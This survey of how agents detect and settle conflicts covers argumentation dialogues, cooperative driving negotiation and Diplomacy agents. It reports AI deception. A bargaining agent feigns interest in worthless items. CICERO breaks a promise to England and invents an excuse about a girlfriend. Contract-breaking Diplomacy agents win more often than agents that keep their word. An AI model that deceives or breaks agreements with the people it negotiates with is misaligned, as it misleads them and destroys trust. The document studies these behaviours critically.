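Suppose the depot has one van, and the parcel agent proposes that the pharmacy agent take it over the river bridge at 8:00 and return it by 9:30. The pharmacy agent believes the bridge is closed and cites a council notice. The parcel agent has no counterargument, so it accepts this and plans a route by the ring road. The van will now be back at 9:45, but the parcels will still arrive before noon. The two agents may also disagree about when the office park's canteen opens, but they don't discuss it because no proposal depends on it.

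Such a process must end if the agents have a finite number of disagreements, every dispute finishes and settles one of them for good, and settling one never creates another. The agents can then have no more disputes than they had disagreements at the start. They either reach a plan that both accept or run out of plans to propose. This reasoning no longer applies if they can reopen old questions or if the roads keep changing while they talk.

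If the partner checks every step, both agents will believe that the agreed plan will reach the goal. The plan can still fail if they share a mistake, such as not knowing that the ring road is flooded. It also may not be the best plan, because the partner objects only to plans it expects to fail.

### Arguing about schedules, rules and goals

Agents with different goals need to argue about goals and actions as well as facts. An *argumentation scheme* is a common pattern of reasoning with critical questions that test where it might fail. One standard catalogue contains about sixty of these patterns (*TRACE*, 2026). In one of them, practical reasoning, an agent argues for an action because it would achieve a goal. The critical questions include whether the action would achieve the goal and whether other goals conflict with it.

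Toniolo, Norman and Sycara (2011) adapted such schemes to agents that already have plans of their own. An agent proposes an action by describing the conditions it needs, its effects and the goal it serves. The other agent then looks for objections by asking four critical questions:

| Critical question | What an objection would show | Example from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action possible given other actions at the same time? | One action undoes something the other needs or brings about | Both agents plan to drive the same van at 8:00 |
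| Does it fit the order of steps in the plan? | The action undoes the result of one step before a later step can use it | The parcel agent would empty a van that the pharmacy agent has just loaded |
| Does any rule apply? | A rule forbids the action, or requires something that conflicts with it | Medicines may not travel with solvents |
| Does the goal conflict with another goal? | Both goals cannot be achieved, so one agent has to drop its goal | One agent wants the loading bay empty overnight and the other wants it full |

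The same researchers tested these schemes in two 2012 studies, *On the benefits of argumentation schemes in deliberative dialogue* and *An Empirical Study of Argumentation Schemes for Deliberative Dialogue*. In both, two agents, a local authority and a humanitarian organisation, had to evacuate people after a disaster. Each agent's plan was consistent on its own, but neither agent knew where the two plans clashed.

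In one example, the authority proposes to cut off the water at a certain site from time 2 to time 3. The humanitarian organisation objects that it needs water there to build a field hospital between times 3 and 5 and run it from 5 to 9. But the water is contaminated, and a rule requires the authority to cut it off. The site is also unsafe until time 20 because the humanitarian organisation has booked excavators there, and another rule forbids it to run a hospital while the site is unsafe. The organisation drops its objection and makes a new plan. It doesn't have time to build and use the hospital before the water is cut off, and it can't wait until time 20 because the hospital has to be running at time 15. It therefore builds the hospital somewhere else.

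Toniolo and colleagues compared three sets of rules for the dialogue. In the control condition, agents could only accept or reject a proposal. Under the one-sided rules, the agent that received a proposal could object to it and the proposer could defend it. Under the two-sided rules, both agents could raise objections and defend their own plans. The agents planned again after each dialogue. The researchers counted a conflict as solved only if it disappeared without an agent dropping a goal.

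The first study included 450 runs for each set of rules. Agents solved about 45% of their conflicts under the two-sided rules and about 33% under the one-sided rules. Both percentages stayed fairly steady as the problems became harder, but in the control condition the percentage fell as the number of conflicts rose.

The second study, which helps explain the first result, used 275 pairs of plans, averaging 50 actions per plan and with 25 to 75 conflicts per pair. Agents in the control condition solved roughly the same number of conflicts however many there were. All three groups removed a similar number of conflicts in total, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.112). But agents that couldn't exchange reasons more often removed a conflict by giving up a goal, so arguing allowed agents to keep more of their goals.

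This is good evidence that explaining an objection is better than a bare refusal, but weaker evidence that argument itself helps. Agents in the control condition did not know when the other agent needed the site, and they replanned by trying times at random. Toniolo and colleagues did not include agents that simply sent each other the times and conditions of the clashing actions. Such agents might have done as well as the ones that argued, since the useful part of the hospital dialogue may have been the list of times when the site was unavailable.

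Some of the simplifications also put the arguing agents at a disadvantage. They discussed one action at a time, couldn't offer an alternative during the dialogue, and chose among their available arguments in no particular order. The two-sided rules led to longer dialogues and more arguments, and the number of arguments grew with the number of conflicts. Even so, more than half of the conflicts remained unresolved.

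Toniolo and colleagues call these dialogues deliberation, but each agent begins with a complete plan and defends it. The dialogues are closer to persuasion by Hitchcock and colleagues' definition. Toniolo and colleagues also compare both sets of rules to types of persuasion that Walton and Krabbe described.

### Two versions of the same goal

Sometimes two agents share a goal but want to achieve it in different ways. In an example from *Conflict resolution with argumentation dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2011), Jenny and Amy want to watch a fun film together. Jenny finds action films fun and wants to see *Terminator*, while Amy finds fantasy films fun and wants to see *The Lord of the Rings*.

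Fan and Toni write the shared goal as "watch film X". Each choice of film is a *realisation* of the goal, and the agents are in conflict when each can defend a different realisation from its own beliefs. For each film in turn, they hold one dialogue to find out whether it suits Jenny and another to find out whether it suits Amy. *Terminator* suits Jenny but not Amy, because it isn't a fantasy film. *The Lord of the Rings* suits both, because Amy has seen the trailer and can tell Jenny that it is also an action film.

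The method separates what an agent will concede from what it won't. Jenny and Amy hold firm on their tastes but may concede factual beliefs and any desires they are willing to give up. A realisation resolves the conflict if each agent can defend it after adding to its own beliefs everything the other is willing to concede. Jenny's taste stays the same, but she changes her mind about the film because she learns that Amy's choice meets Jenny's standard.

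Fan and Toni prove that if both dialogues about some film succeed, that film resolves the conflict. They don't prove the converse, so a failed search would not prove that no film could satisfy both agents. The method suits two agents choosing a van for a joint trip, but it fits less well when the pharmacy and parcel agents compete for one van, because their deliveries are not versions of the same goal.

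The result also depends on someone writing down every relevant belief. Fan and Toni's printed list of Amy's beliefs omits that *The Lord of the Rings* is an action film, so Jenny would have no reason to accept it based on that list alone.

### Adding formal argument to language-model agents

All these methods need the agents to express their beliefs, actions and rules in a common formal language, so in practice people had to write everything in that language. Language models can now do some of this work by extracting arguments from ordinary text and turning the result of a formal calculation back into text. But *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that any guarantee from the formal part holds only if the extracted arguments are accurate and complete. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) adds that the agents themselves must be able to work out how one argument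 supports or refutes another.

*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to settling conflicts over plans, although its agents argue about what a planned piece of software should do. Five agents, all built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, each represent one concern, such as safety, efficiency or energy use. They negotiate in pairs, and a language model then lists their arguments. A critique attacks the proposal it criticises, and a refinement attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers. The system accepts the requirements in the grounded extension.

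In one case, the agents discuss how quickly a self-driving car must combine the data from its sensors. The negotiation produces six arguments:

1. The safety agent asks for up to 500 milliseconds, to allow thorough checks.
2. The efficiency agent objects that the car has only 30 milliseconds.
3. The safety agent suggests a quick check within 30 milliseconds, followed by a thorough one only when something looks wrong.
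4. The efficiency agent wants the thorough check to run in the background, with a fallback.
5. The safety agent adds both.
6. The efficiency agent accepts.

Nothing attacks arguments 5 and 6, so both stand. Argument 1, the original request for 500 milliseconds, also returns to the accepted set, because later arguments defeated its attackers, arguments 2 and 3, and nobody recorded an attack on it from the final design. The calculation is correct, but it includes a requirement that the agents had replaced. Cheng and colleagues treat the old requirement as a record of the original intention and merge it with the final version at a later stage, although their diagram of the case leaves it out. If an agent acted directly on the accepted set, one missing attack could bring back an abandoned plan.

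They compared the system with a version that merged the agents' requests according to priorities, without formal argument:

| | With formal argument | Without |
|---|---|---|
| How well the decisions were justified (1 to 5) | 4.32 | 3.07 |
| Applicable regulatory clauses satisfied | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Average running time | 140 seconds | 55 seconds |

The difference in justification is less impressive than it looks, because the three people who rated 21 requirements saw the record of arguments for the formal system but only the final list for the other. The formal system could also reconstruct the full history of only 41% of the requirements it accepted. It satisfied fewer clauses, though with so few cases this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). The main reason was that it discarded earlier versions of a requirement even when they covered something the final version left out. Extracting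 the arguments and attacks took most of the extra time. Finding the accepted set took less than a second for graphs with fewer than 30 arguments.

Formal argument could not resolve conflicts between incompatible goals. In another test, the efficiency agent's fast design for the car and the energy agent's limit on power attacked each other. The grounded extension left out both, and the system flagged the gap for a person to review. Preferred extensions let the system keep the fast design, but only because the researchers had ranked efficiency above energy use. In Galliers's terms, this manages the conflict without resolving it.

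Another recent design, described in *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), records such disagreements. Its agents label each message by its purpose, such as a challenge or a proposal. Unlike the agents in Hitchcock and colleagues' model, they don't all have to agree, but every session is guaranteed to end with a decision. The decision comes with any remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question.

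Formal rules might also prevent a fluent agent from winning with a weak case. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 13 students and nine systems built on three language models hold 192 debates about British politics. A program tracked each side's claims and concessions and decided who had won. When people compared excerpts for persuasiveness, the nine systems took the top nine places. They did substantially worse under the formal rules, where the students remained competitive. However, the test favors debaters that never give way, because a debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing its own. A debater that does neither can do no worse than draw, but an agent meant to help find a joint plan should sometimes give way. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, were also well behind the best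 models of late 2026.

Language-model agents can deliberate without formal rules for judging arguments. Wang and colleagues had a leader and two workers with different information divide up ten jobs, using a calculator and a program for finding the best allocation. Agents built on GPT-4.1-mini earned 68% of the maximum reward, while a single copy with all the information earned 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that discussion can give agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes. With the stronger GPT-5.1, however, the group earned 76% and the single copy earned 93%. Because the agents shared one reward, the task tested how well they pooled information but not how they would handle plans that serve different goals.

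## 2019: telling believed conflicts from real ones on the road

In 2019 Damm and colleagues published a framework that lets cars work out whether they are in conflict and settle any conflict they find, starting with the messages that reveal least. A car on a motorway needs the first step because its sensors may disagree and it doesn't know what the car behind intends. The agents in Toniolo and colleagues' disaster exercise knew their own plans exactly and only had to find out where the two plans clashed.

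### Planning for several possible worlds

The main example is the lane change described earlier. Car A is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road with an obstacle ahead, and car B is coming up behind in the left-hand lane. A's radar and lidar disagree about B's speed, so A keeps a set of *possible worlds*. Each world describes the past, the present and the possible futures, and B is fast in some worlds and slow in others.

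A *strategy* specifies what a car will do at every point, depending on what it believes has happened so far. A *winning strategy* achieves the car's goals in every world it considers possible. Car A can have a winning strategy even while its sensors disagree. If its only goals are to drive slowly and comfortably without hitting anything, it can stay in its lane and let B pass, whichever sensor is right. The strategy may still fail on the actual road, since the true situation may not be among the worlds that A considers possible.

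Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*, a longer version of the same work, write each goal as a formula about the next few time steps. Comfortable driving, for example, is

G≤3(s_A = medium ∨ s_A = slow)

which means that A's speed stays medium or slow for the next three steps. A also gives each set of goals a value. Here, avoiding a collision and driving comfortably are worth 2 together, avoiding a collision alone is worth 1, and comfort without safety is worth nothing. These formulas are easy to get wrong. The printed one for avoiding collisions compares only how far along the road the cars are, so it would count two cars side by side in different lanes as a crash.

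### The definition of a believed conflict

A believes it may be in conflict with B if A could reach its goals with B's help, but cannot count on reaching them while B pursues goals of its own. In symbols, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

∀(δ_A, δ′_B) ∃M ∈ W_A ∃(δ′_A, δ_B): (δ′_A, δ_B) wins Φ_B in M, but (δ_A, δ_B) does not win Φ_A ∪ Φ_B in M

- W_A is the set of worlds that A considers possible, and M is one of them.
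- Φ_A is the most valuable set of goals that A could reach in all those worlds if B helped. Φ_B is the most valuable set that A thinks B could reach in M if A helped.
- (δ_A, δ′_B) is a joint strategy that achieves Φ_A. It consists of A's own part and the part A would like B to play.
- (δ′_A, δ_B) is a joint strategy that achieves Φ_B. It consists of the part B would like A to play and B's own part.
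- (δ_A, δ_B) is what happens if each plays its own part and neither gets the help it hoped for.

Whatever A plans, there is a possible world in which B's plan would spoil the result for at least one of them.

Suppose A is the pharmacy agent at the depot and believes that only one van works. It has to leave by 8:30 and would like the parcel agent to wait. The parcel agent could meet its own deadline by taking the van at 8:00 if the pharmacy agent stayed out of the way. If each agent carries out only its own part of the plan it prefers, both need the same van, so the pharmacy agent believes there is a possible conflict. When it learns that a second van is in bay 4, it can rule out every world in which the two plans clash.

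The definition is broad. Even with one van, both deliveries can succeed if the parcel agent leaves at 9:30, but the pharmacy agent still sees a possible conflict because it can't be sure the parcel agent will wait. Under Damm and colleagues' stricter test for fully informed agents, this would not count as a conflict.

A assumes B will pursue its own goals sensibly. When the two cars drive side by side, A doesn't expect B to swerve into it, because a crash would defeat B's goals too. But if a broken-down car blocks B's lane and B has no way to avoid a collision, A can no longer predict what B will do and believes they are in conflict.

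### Four steps, and what each message rules out

If A finds no winning strategy, the two cars go through up to four steps. Damm and colleagues illustrate each with a variation of the lane change:

| Step | Why A has no winning strategy | What B contributes | What A can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share observations | A wants to pull out after B if B is fast and before B if it is slow, but its sensors disagree | B reports that it is fast | Every world where B is slow |
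| Share strategies | A believes that B is fast, but B is far enough back to brake hard before it arrives | B reports that it won't brake | Every world where B slows down |
| Share goals | B doesn't say whether it will brake | B adopts A's goal that B should stay fast | Every world where B slows down |
| Agree which goals to give up | A wants to change lanes immediately and B wants to go fast | Both cars accept a joint strategy | Nothing, because the goals themselves clash |

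In the first three cases, A can then pull out after B has passed. In the last case, the cars compare the values of the goals they could achieve together. Avoiding a collision comes first for both, and B has priority because it is in the fast lane, so B keeps its speed while A gives up going fast and changing lanes immediately.

Each step demands more of the cars. A's sensors can already partly measure B's speed, and reporting it doesn't limit what B may do. B's plan is more private, since no sensor can detect it. To share goals, A has to reveal what it wants and B has to commit to a limit on its own driving. A car has to give up a goal only in the last step, after the cars have tried everything that might have made this unnecessary.

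### Tracing a contradiction to its source

A can ask the right question only if it knows which information is causing the problem. Damm and colleagues therefore label each belief with its source, as in "radar: car B is fast" and "lidar: car B is slow". A source may be a sensor, a rule or another car, and A must accept either all of a source's information or none of it.

A *justification graph* records which sources A has combined. The individual sources are at the bottom, and each node above them contains all the information from the nodes it is linked to. No node may contain a contradiction, so A cannot combine the radar and the lidar. A needs one node that combines the radar with the laws of physics and another that combines the lidar with them. Each node gives A a separate set of possible worlds.

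Suppose A considers pulling out after B has passed. This plan works in the worlds based on the radar but not in those based on the lidar, where A would rather go first. When A's program collects the statements that make the plan fail, it finds the lidar reading among them. A therefore knows to ask about B's present speed before B's plans. If B answers that it is moving fast and A trusts the answer, A discards the lidar reading.

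### The prototype and its limits

The procedure for finding and settling a conflict works as follows:

1. Group A's information into consistent sets of possible worlds.
2. List the joint strategies that would achieve A's best set of goals if B helped.
3. Test A's part of each strategy against everything B might do to achieve its own goals. If a combination fails, record the sources responsible and discard the strategy.
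4. If a strategy survives, use it. Otherwise, go through the four steps of disclosure in order, repeating the analysis whenever A learns something new.

Damm and colleagues implemented this in a Java program that uses Yices, a solver that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. In their model, two cars move from position to position on a two-lane road and can change lanes or speed. The program uses Yices to check whether a strategy could fail to reach its goal. If Yices finds a way for it to fail, the strategy isn't safe; otherwise, every possible course of events reaches the goal.

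They tried variations of what they call a toy example, but report neither the number of variations nor the running times. They knew of no efficient solver for their full logic, so they reduced a restricted form of it to a problem that the Yices solver could handle. The prototype shows that a program can do the analysis, but we don't know whether a car could do it quickly enough in traffic.

The procedure is guaranteed to end only if nothing on the road changes while the cars exchange messages and each message rules out worlds without adding new ones. It ignores deadlocks, such as A waiting for B's plan while B waits for A's. It also covers only two cars and treats any others as part of the surroundings. If the two cannot agree on which goals to give up, an outside arbiter has to decide.

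The values of the goals also come from outside. Damm and colleagues say these values should reflect ethics and law, but don't explain how to set them. In the last lane-change example, the outcome depends on giving priority to the fast lane.

Another weakness is that A trusts B. If B were slow and didn't want A to pull out in front of it, B could claim to be fast. A would then wrongly discard the worlds in which B is slow, and wait. Zlotkin and Rosenschein had looked for rules under which agents gain nothing by lying, but this framework has no such rules.

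### Right of way as a dialogue game

In many traffic conflicts, rules already determine who goes first. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) proposed that agents apply such rules through a short dialogue game. All the agents share a *culture*, which lists the arguments they may use and the attacks between those arguments, as in Dung's theory.

Suppose an ambulance and a fire engine meet at a junction, and their culture gives ambulances priority over fire engines. The ambulance claims right of way. The fire engine replies that it is a fire engine, which defeats the unsupported claim. The ambulance answers that it is an ambulance, the fire engine has no reply, and the ambulance goes first. If the culture gave fire engines priority, the ambulance would have no answer and would have to wait.

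A *verifier function* checks whether an argument is true of the agent that uses it. For instance, a car that has run a red light can claim right of way as an emergency vehicle only if it is one. But the check relies on the agent's own knowledge, so a mistaken agent can still pass it.

Raymond and colleagues tested the resulting explanations on 35 people, who played a game in which they had to cross a grid without colliding with eight artificial agents. Each person played under two, four or nine rules, once with hints drawn from the dialogues and once without. People scored higher with hints when there were nine rules (p = 0.019), but lower with hints when there were two (p = 0.03). The study is evidence that explanations help people follow complicated rules. It doesn't test how well the method settles conflicts between vehicles, because the artificial agents always followed the rules correctly.

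The 2019 version assumes that the agents know everything relevant about each other. In *Agree to Disagree*, Raymond, Malencia and colleagues (2021) dropped this assumption and limited how much each agent would reveal. In their example, two passengers want the same priority seat. One can suggest that she is older, but she has to state her age to do so. The other can then compare their ages and may not need to disclose her own. If a passenger's best argument is a medical condition she won't reveal, she has to concede, even if she deserves the seat. In simulations, Raymond and colleagues found a trade-off between privacy and fairness, which agents could reduce by choosing their arguments better.

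### Talking in ordinary language

Both 2019 proposals require someone to write down the possible actions or the rules in advance. With language models, vehicles can describe their situation and intentions in ordinary words. *LangCoop* (2025) argues that this would let people check the messages and let human drivers and vehicles with different software take part.

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoopReflect*, tested the idea in a driving simulator. In some scenarios, a vehicle needed to know about something it couldn't see, which another could tell it. In others, the vehicles' plans clashed and they had to negotiate. Untrained agents that could talk succeeded in fewer than half of their trials in every scenario. Cui and colleagues then let agents learn from their mistakes, either by reflecting individually or by holding a debriefing in which they agreed on a strategy for next time:

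| Scenario | Individual reflection, silent | Individual reflection, talking | Group debriefing, talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information: overtaking | 0% | 34% | 94% |
| Missing information: red light | 6% | 48% | 93% |
| Missing information: left turn | 23% | 48% | 92% |
| Clashing plans: overtaking | 37% | 43% | 96% |
| Clashing plans: joining a highway | 84% | 80% | 93% |
| Clashing plans: leaving a highway | 67% | 46% | 81% |

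When agents had reflected individually, talking helped in all three scenarios with missing information, but in only one of the three with clashing plans. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Cui and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from debriefing to the strategies the agents had agreed on, which specified what each agent should say and how the others should respond. They didn't test debriefed agents that drove in silence. Such agents might have done nearly as well where plans clashed, if they had already agreed who would give way.

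The agents also misunderstood long messages and eventually settled on short ones such as "hold" and "go". With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, each decision took about 10 seconds, although the simulation required one every half second. A much smaller model trained to imitate the successful agents took 0.14 to 0.45 seconds. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) concludes that such systems still need a shared picture of the situation, synchronised timing, a reliable link to the vehicle's controls, and safety checks.

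Detecting the conflict matters as much as discussing it. In the system that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLMDriver*, describe, vehicles broadcast their planned paths, and only those whose paths could clash form a group and negotiate. After each round, an evaluator judges whether they agree and whether their new paths are safe and efficient. Liu and colleagues added these parts one at a time:

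| Version | Tasks completed without fault |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 13% |
| Negotiation without grouping | 0% |
| Negotiation within groups | 65% |
| With feedback on safety and efficiency | 74% |
| With feedback on agreement as well | 80% |

Without grouping, the vehicles kept stopping and covered only about 10% of their routes. A method based on traffic rules, with no negotiation, completed 72% of the tasks. It matched the full system at intersections, but when vehicles had to change lanes, it completed 25% of the tasks, compared with the full system's 50%.

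Vehicles may also get stuck if each proposes only one plan. For example, one wants to turn left, another wants to go straight, and each keeps asking the other to give way. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, had vehicles offer several plans at once and scored each joint plan as follows:

score = 0.5 × safety + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.3 × agreement

The vehicles adopt a plan that scores at least 0.85. If each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, a perfectly safe and efficient plan needs an agreement score of only 0.5. If no plan reaches 0.85 after three rounds, the vehicles use the highest-scoring one, which may manage the conflict without resolving it. As in Damm and colleagues' last step, the result depends on weights that someone else has chosen.

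This system completed 81% of the tasks, against 80% for Liu and colleagues' system. The gap was wider for lane changes, at 63% against 50%. But all the lane-change results are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight such tasks and that the systems differed on one.

These three systems all assume that the vehicles want to help one another. *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) instead has two agents, one for self-driving vehicles and one for human drivers, bargain over how much of the road each group gets. They have five rounds to make claims that add up to no more than the whole road. If they fail, a fixed rule divides it in proportion to the traffic. The agents agreed in 32% of trials when both wanted as much of the road as possible, and in 99% when both wanted a fair division. The fair-minded agents often left part of the road unclaimed, but they still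 reached agreements that used the road well in 98 of 135 trials, compared with 42 for the aggressive agents.

Background knowledge about traffic did not always help the agents agree. When a fair-minded agent for the human drivers faced an aggressive agent for the self-driving vehicles, they agreed in 70% of trials without this knowledge and in 55% with it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the drivers' agent used what it knew about reaction times and safe distances to justify asking for more of the road.

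## 2022: negotiators that learned to tie messages to plans

An agent that bargains in ordinary language has to decide what to ask for and how to word it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to do both at once. Two agents chatted to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each agent, but they valued the items differently and couldn't see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

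The first version learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then let it practise against a copy of itself, with points as the reward. They kept the copy fixed because when both learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language. They also made the agent plan ahead. Before each turn, it drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest average score.

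The improved agent sometimes pretended to want items that had no value to it. In one conversation, only the hats had any value to it, but it first asked for the books as well. When the human refused, it conceded the books, took both hats and scored the maximum 10 points, while the human scored 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training conversations had generally been honest.

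The improved agent beat the imitating version by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, no better than the 4.7 the imitating version had earned. It often repeated the same demand in new words, and many people preferred to walk away with nothing. It reached a deal in 57% of its conversations with people, compared with 77% for the imitating version.

Unlike agents that talk about plans, these agents never had to keep a promise, because they had nothing left to do once they had divided the items.

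### A game of private promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls more than half of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack. Players need this help to make progress, and it works only if their orders match.

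Players do not have to keep their promises, but one who breaks a promise may have trouble finding partners later. Researchers also get a record of what each player said and then did.

### How CICERO wrote its messages

In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced CICERO in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Meta built it to play the full game with people. CICERO used a planning program to choose moves and a language model to write messages about them, two jobs that the 2017 networks had combined.

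CICERO first predicted what every player would do. It started from a model of how people usually move, given the board and the conversation so far, and then adjusted for each player's interests. It assumed that player i would try to maximise

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i gives the probability that player i chooses each possible move, and π_−i gives the same for everyone else. Player i's expected payoff is u_i, τ_i is the prediction based on human play, and D_KL measures how far π_i departs from τ_i. A large λ keeps the predicted π_i close to human play, while a small λ makes it depend mostly on player i's expected payoff.

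To calculate this, CICERO multiplied the human-based probability of each move by exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected value to the player, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose the conversation suggests an 80% chance that England will retreat and a 20% chance of an attack, but attacking is worth 2λ more to England. The weight on attacking grows about 7.4 times relative to retreating, so the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 65%. Because each player's best move depends on the others' moves, CICERO repeated the calculation and averaged the results across rounds. It gave a promise less weight when the speaker would gain by breaking it, and had no separate lie detector during play.

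CICERO then chose its own moves for the turn, with a slight preference for moves that fitted what it had said. It also picked a move for the player it was writing to, choosing the plausible one that would help CICERO most. Together, the moves chosen for both players formed the *intent* of the message. If CICERO planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the language model might ask Italy for that support.

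CICERO's language model learned to tie messages to plans from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. A second model had labelled each message with the moves it seemed to imply. It was trained only on situations in which the players appeared truthful, so that it would label a false promise with the promised moves rather than the moves the player went on to make. Experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but not the plan.

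Filters then removed bad drafts. One group looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter rejected messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how the other players would react to each draft and rejected any that would make CICERO's planned move less valuable, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack.

CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message. In one example it played France and offered England a truce, and its next move depended on the answer:

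| England's reply | What CICERO planned |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet withdraws | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast, since England will probably retreat (85%) |
| Refuses, because it can't trust CICERO | Attack Edinburgh and keep the armies on the coast, since England will probably attack (about 90%) |
| Agrees, but only if CICERO also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies in place, because leaving would be too dangerous |

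CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It also won a tournament with 21 participants. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, and the other players didn't know they were facing an AI.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that CICERO did not consider how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game. CICERO's intents covered only moves, so it also had little control over when to ask a question, reveal information or explain itself. It could propose a joint attack, but it could not plan the kind of question that uncovered the electricians' real objection in Galliers's example.

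### How much the talk mattered

A high score doesn't show whether CICERO won by negotiating or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, first tested this in 180 games between copies of CICERO. In each game, four copies were silent and three sent ordinary CICERO messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect that could have been zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

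The researchers then ran 24 games with people, who knew that an AI was taking part. CICERO won 20 of them. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before the negotiation and checked whether the player later adopted a move that somebody else had suggested:

| Who made the suggestion | To a person | To CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% successful | 8.6% successful |
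| CICERO | 10.9% successful | 7.0% successful |

People were about twice as persuasive as CICERO when they talked to other people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO was good because it "knows what moves to make", and that it didn't react much to what others said. The truce example shows that CICERO could change its plans in response to a reply, but the experiment suggests that such changes seldom decided a game.

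The results do not show that talk was useless to CICERO against people, because the researchers silenced copies of it only in games without people. Some of the prejudice against its suggestions may also have come from players knowing an AI was present.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the tactics in human games. Players who discussed specific moves tended to gain more supply centres that year (a correlation of 0.24). The correlations for rapport and reasoning were slightly weaker. Discussion may not have caused the gains in supply centres, though, since players in strong positions may have more to discuss.

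### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. They based its messages on the moves it intended to make so that it would be honest and easier to coordinate with. One of its developers, Mike Lewis, had said that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game records and disagreed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea against any invader, and reported to Germany once England believed this. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't merely have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise. In another game, CICERO broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia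 to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

CICERO's design helps explain such behaviour. Its intents tied messages to its own planned moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated people filled in the moves for later turns, so a promise of lasting peace was closer to a guess about human behaviour than to a decision. CICERO could also change its plan after making a promise. The excuse about the girlfriend didn't concern moves, so the planner had no control over it.

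The two sides also mean different things by honesty. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs to achieve some goal other than the truth, even if it doesn't intend to lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies a similar standard and points to the filter that hid hostile plans. In Galliers's terms, withholding a warning is concealing but not mendacious. The promise to defend the North Sea is harder to excuse under either definition.

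Park and colleagues' examples show that CICERO sometimes deceived people, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program flagged a broken commitment in 0.8% of CICERO's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. But about half of the flags were wrong, and the program missed broken promises of alliance that didn't mention a specific move. Players suspected a lie in 14.4% of CICERO's messages and 7.1% of other people's. But they were poor judges of this, correctly spotting only five lies by other people.

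### When agents can break agreements

The same year, DeepMind researchers studied promises without the ambiguity of ordinary language. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave Diplomacy agents formal contracts for the next turn. A contract between agents i and j is a pair

D = (R_i, R_j), with R_i ⊆ A_i and R_j ⊆ A_j

A_i contains every action open to agent i, and R_i contains the ones that the contract still allows. Anything outside R_i breaks the agreement.

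The agents could reach deals under two different sets of rules. Under the first, the only possible contract was a peace agreement, which took effect if both agents proposed it. Under the second, each agent could offer every other agent a contract that specified all the moves both would make that turn. Each agent then picked one contract from those it had made or received, and two agents had a deal only if they picked the same one. To judge a contract, an agent simulated what might happen with and without it, then looked for a large product of the two sides' gains, following the rule Nash proposed for bargaining.

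When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents. Agents that could make only peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often as silent agents.

Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their contracts. The more sophisticated type assumed its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

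The researchers tried two defences. Some agents refused to deal with a contract-breaker for the rest of the game, which reduced its advantage and sometimes removed it. Others punished it by choosing moves that maximised

V_i − αV_j

where V_i is the punisher's estimated chance of winning, V_j is the contract-breaker's, and α was set to 1. Suppose one move gives the punisher a 20% chance and the contract-breaker 30%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. The punisher chooses the second, giving up 3 points of its own chance to take 15 from the other agent. When punishers outnumbered contract-breakers, breaking contracts no longer paid.

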